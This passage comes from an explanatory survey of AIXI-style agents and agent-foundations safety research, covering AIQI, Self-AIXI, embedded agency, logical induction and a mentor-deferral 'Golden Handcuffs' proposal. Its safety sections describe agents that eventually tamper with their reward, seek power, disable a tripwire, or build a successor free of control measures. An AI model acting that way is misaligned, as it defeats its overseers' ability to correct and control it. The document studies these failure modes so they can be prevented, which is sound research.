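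Catt and colleagues tested MC-AIXI-CTW with one change. When a simulation went beyond the part of the future its search had already explored, the modified program chose moves using a prediction of its own behavior, whereas the original chose them at random. After 10,000 cycles, the modified program averaged 1.08 in the cheese maze and 0.5 in the tiger task, while the original averaged −1.0 and −0.29. The modified program also did better in a small grid world, but not significantly better or worse in Kuhn poker or rock-paper-scissors. Each result came from a single run, so luck may account for some of the gap. Veness and colleagues had already tried a similar change in 2011 and found it helped in the cheese maze. Both experiments support using self-prediction to aid search, but neither shows that it can replace search.

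### AIQI

AIQI, which Kim and Lee published in February 2026, predicts the total reward that each action will bring over the next *H* cycles, without modeling the world.

The agent learns each cycle's total only after a delay. If *H* is 4, then in cycle 100 it does not yet know the totals for cycles 97, 98 and 99. AIQI therefore uses several predictors in rotation. With four of them, the predictor for cycle 100 learns from the totals for cycles 96, 92, 88 and so on, which are all known by then.

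AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible reward if it has a grain of truth about its own future rewards and its designers set its parameters to suit that margin. For a margin of 0.1, with rewards discounted by 1% per cycle of delay, the proof requires AIQI to total its rewards over at least 917 cycles, round each total to one of at least 10,000 levels, and use about 1,300 predictors.

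Kim and Lee ran a far smaller version. It used context trees, looked 2, 4 or 12 cycles ahead, and rounded rewards to 9 or 13 levels. It had only as many predictors as cycles in its horizon, fewer than the proof requires, so the theorem does not cover it. In eight runs each of rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a grid world, it earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. The comparison tested speed, since MC-AIXI-CTW simulated only 40 or 200 futures per move. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play these games optimally with far more computation.

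Because AIQI has no world model, it can choose badly when it learns from someone else's behavior. Suppose a left door leads to a reward of 1 for anyone who then makes the correct move, while a right door always gives 0.2. If the previous player made the wrong move nine times out of ten after going left, AIQI learns to predict 0.1 for the left door and chooses the right. An agent that had learned the rules could work out that it would get more reward by going left and making the correct move.

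### Errors that planning seeks out

An approximate agent can also fail in ways that its ideal version would not. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* describes a model that predicts almost perfectly during training but causes the planner that uses it to choose badly. Suppose an agent practises by making 20 random left-or-right choices per episode. One sequence of choices earns a reward with probability 1/4, but the model wrongly predicts 3/4. Every other sequence earns a reward with probability 1/2. Practice reaches the mispredicted sequence only about once in a million episodes, so the model's average error is tiny. A planner that relies on the model will choose that sequence every time.

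MC-AIXI-CTW is vulnerable to this kind of failure because it learns largely from random actions and then searches for the most rewarding plan. The risk is greater for longer plans because random actions cover a smaller share of the possibilities.

### Do these agents test the safety objections?

The benchmark games could not show whether an agent would take control of its reward, because the score was calculated by code the agent could not change. No move could damage the computer that ran the agent, and the opponents were fixed strategies rather than copies of the agent. The toy world in AIXIjs lets an agent tamper with its reward, but only because the designers added that option.

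If Self-AIXI's performance converges on AIXI's, then wherever tampering is the best plan, Self-AIXI will eventually earn about as much as AIXI would by tampering. Catt and colleagues see a safety advantage in the agent's separate model of itself, which people could inspect, but they add that this advantage disappears if the self-model is a black box. Even a readable self-model would only help people foresee the tampering, because the agent's goal is unchanged. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* also describes Self-AIXI as a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, so the argument for defecting against a copy in a single round still applies. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) connects a modified form of Self-AIXI's objective with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes. Its argument for power-seeking is mathematical and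 doesn't rest on observed behavior.

AIQI's guarantee has a similar consequence. If tampering remains possible and would raise reward by more than the chosen margin, the agent must eventually tamper or find something nearly as rewarding to stay within that margin. AIQI's random actions add a risk that AIXI does not take. If one of four available actions is always fatal and AIQI acts at random once in 10,000 cycles, random actions alone will kill it after 40,000 cycles on average.

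We may learn more about current AI systems from theory than from these small programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes its embedded agents as a theoretical model of agents built on large pretrained models, noting that both predict actions and percepts together.

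## How did the debate shape agent foundations?

Agent foundations is the branch of AI safety research that seeks a mathematical account of how an agent should reason, decide and improve itself when it is part of the world it acts on. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, did much of this work, often by starting from AIXI and asking what was missing. The mailing-list argument directly influenced their decision theory, because the same people continued the argument. Its connection to their theory of mathematical uncertainty is mostly resemblance rather than influence. Hutter's students and colleagues developed a separate line of safety research that keeps AIXI's basic design but changes its rewards, prior or environment.

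### Unbounded analysis

In 2003 Yudkowsky used AIXI to test designers' intuitions. The institute later turned this into a method called unbounded analysis, in which researchers work out how a program would behave on an impossibly large computer. If they could solve a problem with unlimited computing power, the remaining work is to make the solution efficient, but if they could not write the program even then, they do not yet understand the problem.

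The standard example, from the reference entry *Unbounded analysis*, is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must conceal a human player. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because one move does not follow necessarily from the last as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation. Although no computer could finish the search, Shannon knew what a chess machine had to do, which Poe had not. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion.

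Hutter did something similar for agents that learn and pursue rewards. The entry calls AIXI a watershed because it was the first complete specification of an unbounded agent, which let critics show precisely how such an agent's goals could conflict with people's. Yudkowsky also uses AIXI to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal.

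The comparison with Shannon's chess search fits AIXI-tl better than AIXI, because Shannon's search would eventually finish and AIXI's calculation would not. However, tree search remained central to practical chess programs, while no working AI is based on AIXI-tl's proof search.

The method can go wrong because nobody can run the program and find the mistakes. Researchers can assume away the difficult part. For example, an agent could decide whether to trust its successor by simulating it exactly, but it would then have to be larger than the successor, and the point was to explain how an agent could build something at least as capable as itself. Researchers therefore required the agent to approve its successor without predicting every action, which led them to proofs and the Löbian obstacle. Researchers can also hide the difficulty in an undefined term. Someone could repair AIXI on paper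 by adding "the expected value of any damage to the agent's hardware" to its equation, but would still have to explain how to calculate it.

### From the copy problem to updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Dai link the copy challenge to later decision theory. Yudkowsky's Golden Law was that an agent should choose as if it determined the output of the computation it shares with its copies. This is close to the central rule of timeless decision theory, which he set out in 2010. Dai, who had questioned the Golden Law on the AGI list, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. AIXI-tl was a precisely defined example of an agent that would lose the game, but the underlying idea is older. Hofstadter had described superrationality in 1983, and philosophers had debated Newcomb's paradox since 1969.

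Dai's theory evaluates whole policies using the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{w} P(w)\,U(w,\pi)$$

Here *P*(*w*) is the initial probability of world *w*, and *U*(*w*, π) is how well things go in that world if the agent's policy is π. A standard test is a game in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. An agent that has seen tails and considers only what can still happen will refuse, but an updateless agent will pay.

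AIXI cannot properly represent a game in which its reward after a coin flip lands heads depends on what it would choose after tails, because its world programs read only the actions it actually takes.

Putting the agent inside its own model creates a new difficulty. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), illustrate it with an agent that may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent knows its own code. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so brings more money, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The agent then goes wrong as follows:

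1. If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's logic can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable.

Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5. Making it uncertain about its hardware may not help, because an agent that almost always goes left might think it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect going right to end badly. AIXI avoids this problem because its world programs accept either action as input. The boundary between agent and environment that makes AIXI defect against its copy also gives it a simple way to predict what would happen if it acted differently.

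### From the anvil to "Embedded Agency"

Bensinger's criticism of AIXI was part of a search for what he and Yudkowsky called naturalized induction, a method of learning like Solomonoff's for an agent that knows it is a physical object. Soares and Fallenstein included naturalized induction in the institute's 2014 research agenda, grouping it under "highly reliable agent design" with decision theory, reasoning under mathematical uncertainty, and trust in more capable successors. AIXI also directly influenced Soares, who took the problems that Solomonoff and Hutter had solved for an observer outside the world and tried to state them for an agent that is inside the world and computed by it.

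Demski and Garrabrant later brought these problems together by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold every possible game in his head, affects the game only through the controller, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an exact model of it, and she is made of the same material, so her choice is also a fact about the world.

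AIXI is a theory of how agents like Alexei work. Demski and Garrabrant call it "a bit of a foil", but also an inspiration, because they want to understand agents like Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand agents like Alexei. They divide this task into four overlapping problems, three of which had clear forerunners in the arguments about AIXI and related agents.

| Problem | What makes it hard for Emmy | Forerunner |
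|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Her choice is part of the world, which may contain copies of her | The copy challenge |
| Embedded world-models | Every model she can store is simpler than the world | AIXI's inability to model itself, and the anvil |
| Robust delegation | She must trust a successor more intelligent than she is | The dispute over the Gödel machine |
| Subsystem alignment | A search she runs may produce a program with its own goals | None as clear, though AIXI-tl runs a search of this kind |

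The second problem undermines AIXI's way of learning, which relies on having a true hypothesis on its list. Emmy's list contains only simplifications, so enough detailed evidence would contradict them all. She needs a way to keep using a model she knows is partly false. She may also discover that her goal refers to things that do not exist in her improved model, like someone trying to preserve a substance that turns out to be a mixture.

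### Uncertainty about mathematics

Unlike AIXI, which has unlimited time to calculate, a real agent sometimes has to guess the answer to a calculation. Ordinary probability theory gives it little help, because it assigns probability 1 to every true mathematical statement, whether or not anyone has proved it. In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues at the institute proposed logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to statements before they are proved or disproved.

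"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price, between $0 and $1, is the statement's probability. The prices count as reasonable if no trader who uses an efficient algorithm can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for shares in statements that some distant digit of π is a 7. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells these shares makes an average of 10 cents per share. To prevent unlimited profits, the market must lower its price. If no efficient method can predict the digits better than this one-in-ten frequency does, the price settles at about 10 cents.

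Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer can set such prices, though their algorithm is far too slow to use. It learns from patterns in earlier answers without waiting for a proof. AIXI-tl's weakness in the hash game is that it cannot do this. A logical inductor could come to assign a high probability to the current string being like all the earlier ones.

This is only a resemblance, since logical induction grew out of the institute's agenda and earlier work on probability and logic. A designer could not simply add it to AIXI-tl, because AIXI-tl's guarantee depends on proved estimates. Demski and Garrabrant still listed combining logical induction with updateless decision theory as an open problem. An updateless agent has to choose as if from the point before it learned anything, and it is unclear what that means for mathematical facts it has already worked out.

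### Hutter's students and colleagues

Legg, who had tried to guess Yudkowsky's task in 2003, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), with Hutter. The thesis develops the measure now called Legg–Hutter intelligence. He ended it by asking whether building intelligent machines was a good idea, and argued that people should prepare for the risks.

Several of Hutter's later students made safety their main subject. Everitt studied reward tampering and then joined DeepMind, and Leike went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) gives an earlier account of the boxed agent BoMAI. These researchers usually accept that AIXI is separate from its environment and ask how to make a powerful reward maximiser less dangerous. The institute's researchers more often wanted to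 remove that separation first.

Hutter himself now defends AIXI as a tool for research on the safety of artificial superintelligence (ASI). In his summary of his November 2024 talk "ASI Safety via AIXI", listed in *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, he calls AIXI and its variants "ideally suited" to studying safety questions rigorously and says that mathematics backs up every claim in the talk. The forum thread *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter* contains a condensed transcript.

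In the talk, Hutter treated tampering with rewards and observations as a central danger, although in 2005 he had expected that in many cases AIXI would not hack its reward. His remedies included randomising the reward function so that the agent does not push one imperfect goal to an extreme, and removing its incentive to change its own goals. He also proposed pessimistic agents that leave risky decisions to a mentor, and agents that act in short episodes and so gain nothing from long-term power. Another proposal was to use negative rewards to make an agent prefer to stop functioning once it becomes superhuman. He preferred this to an explicit tripwire, which a capable agent might disable. Martin and colleagues had warned, however, that an agent seeking its own destruction could also be dangerous.

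According to a participant in the thread, Hutter also invited doctoral students to prove or disprove that an agent in control of its reward would keep protecting itself and gathering resources. So he still considered the step from wireheading to seeking power a conjecture.

Hutter was more confident in the model than his results justified. He told the audience that nobody had yet "poked a hole" in the definition of intelligence behind AIXI, but he and Leike had proved in 2015 that the ranking this definition produces depends heavily on the choice of universal machine.

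### Is this kind of theory useful?

Muehlhauser and Hibbard gave the main early defence in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014). Luke Muehlhauser was then the institute's executive director, and Hibbard had been one of its sharpest critics in 2003. They argued that current safety methods, such as testing and formal verification, apply only to systems that already exist, whereas mathematical models can reveal the problems of a whole class of future agents. They compared this to Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that the laws of physics allow an encyclopaedia to fit on the head of a pin, decades before anyone could write that small.

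AIXI itself does not fit this analogy, because no physical machine could run it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore relied on computable variants, and said that the results they cited on wireheading and value learning did not require infinite computation. They accepted that approximating AIXI might not lead to human-level AI. They made a better comparison with Butler Lampson's 1973 analysis of the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Lampson's theoretical models gave computer security researchers a problem to work on. A model can do that without closely resembling the systems that are eventually built, provided that those systems share the feature that causes the problem.

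The institute had already heard doubts about its approach in an October 2013 conversation (MIRI, 2014) with Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford; Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later became chief executive of Anthropic. Steinhardt thought that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI and that statistical ones could be very robust. Karnofsky expected better AI tools to help solve many of the hardest problems later. Yudkowsky replied that progress might be too fast by then, and that sufficiently helpful tools might not be safe.

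In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) also published, Yudkowsky accepted that after a thousand successful draws from an unchanging barrel, the next draw is very likely to succeed. But he thought that a system that becomes superintelligent is no longer drawing from the same barrel. Steinhardt answered that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Amodei similarly suggested that many dangerous AIs might first make mistakes about the world that stopped them from doing much harm. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could predict the world accurately and still have bad values, because experience corrects only false beliefs.

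The two sides were closer on formal methods than these positions suggest. Yudkowsky wanted proofs about the agent's reasoning, above all the part that changes the agent's own code, and did not expect anyone to prove theorems about the outside world. Muehlhauser raised a problem with Solomonoff induction itself, since an AI relying on an approximation of it could never consider some hypotheses that might be true.

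A more direct complaint is that theories of this kind have not helped anyone find or fix a fault in a working AI. Describing a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, even if possible, might not help predict how the network will fail. Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on several recent papers, replies in *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* and acknowledges a career interest in the answer. Wyeth argues that AI has developed in a way that suits AIXI quite well. Developers first train a large model to predict, which gives them probabilities but little insight into its workings, and then train it further with rewards. Self-improvement has so far meant faster software engineering rather than an agent that proves theorems about its next version, so the Löbian obstacle has mattered less than expected.

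Wyeth also thinks studying AIXI gives designers realistic expectations about what they can control. Even someone who could inspect every program in AIXI's prior could not reliably tell what AIXI believed, because no general method can predict a program's behavior from its code. A safety plan might therefore depend on access to the agent's predictions, or on broad features such as a short horizon, but it should not depend on finding a part of the agent labelled "human values".

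AIXI only partly matches systems trained with rewards. It plans explicitly, but as Wyeth concedes, training with rewards produces behavior without exposing any plan. A commenter objected that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment", the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal its training rewarded. AIXI pursues reward by definition, so it can't be used to explain how a system might come to pursue a different goal.

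Wyeth answered that a bad prior could give AIXI a lasting false belief about what produces reward, which might look much the same from outside. Wyeth also suggested that a network that generalises well across many tasks may end up pursuing reward as AIXI does. The theory of AIXI cannot establish this, because it is a prediction about training. Wyeth expects any guarantees to hold for real systems only approximately and in the long run, and therefore looks to AIXI more for help in controlling an AI than for help in giving it exactly the right values.

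### Where the research stands in 2026

The institute turned towards policy and public communication in 2024, but research on both sides continues. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, call universal AI a "theoretically well understood" endpoint of machine intelligence. That description fits an agent outside its world better than one inside it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes the most direct ways of embedding AIXI as seriously neglected. One advantage of its preferred approach, AIXI with a reflective oracle, is that a computer could run a version that keeps improving its answer and can be interrupted at any time. Meulemans and colleagues have added a second framework, the reflective universal inductor, in which agents can model one another. Others are still studying the prior, as in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*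 (2026).

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents the most developed recent safety proposal. Its agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*, for a large *L*. After long experience of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain from a new plan and a risk of large losses. If *L* is 1,000, a new plan with a 1% chance of bringing −1,000 forever is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's best available plan is worth −1 or less, so with this *L*, a 0.2% chance of that outcome is enough to make the mentor step in.

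The agent takes these threats seriously because the universal prior includes worlds in which everything goes well until some event first occurs, and every later reward is −*L*. Experience cannot rule out such a world until the event happens. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior traps AIXI in a bad policy in much the same way, but here the fear of departing from past experience serves as a safeguard. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent never brings about an event *E* before a mentor has done so, provided that

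$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where *K*(*E*) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event and *C* is a constant. Each extra bit needed to describe a catastrophe doubles the required *L*, and a larger *L* makes the agent more timid.

They also proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost always. It learns from the mentors by handing them control at random, less and less often, but the decline is slow. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, the schedule in the proof still leaves mentors in charge about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion.

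Nobody can compute this agent exactly, and it is as wary of beneficial novelties as of dangerous ones, so it may be unable to achieve things its mentors can't. The guarantee also assumes that the mentors never cause the catastrophe. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who then took control of the original might be powerless to stop the successor. They thank participants in a 2026 agent foundations conference for discussions.
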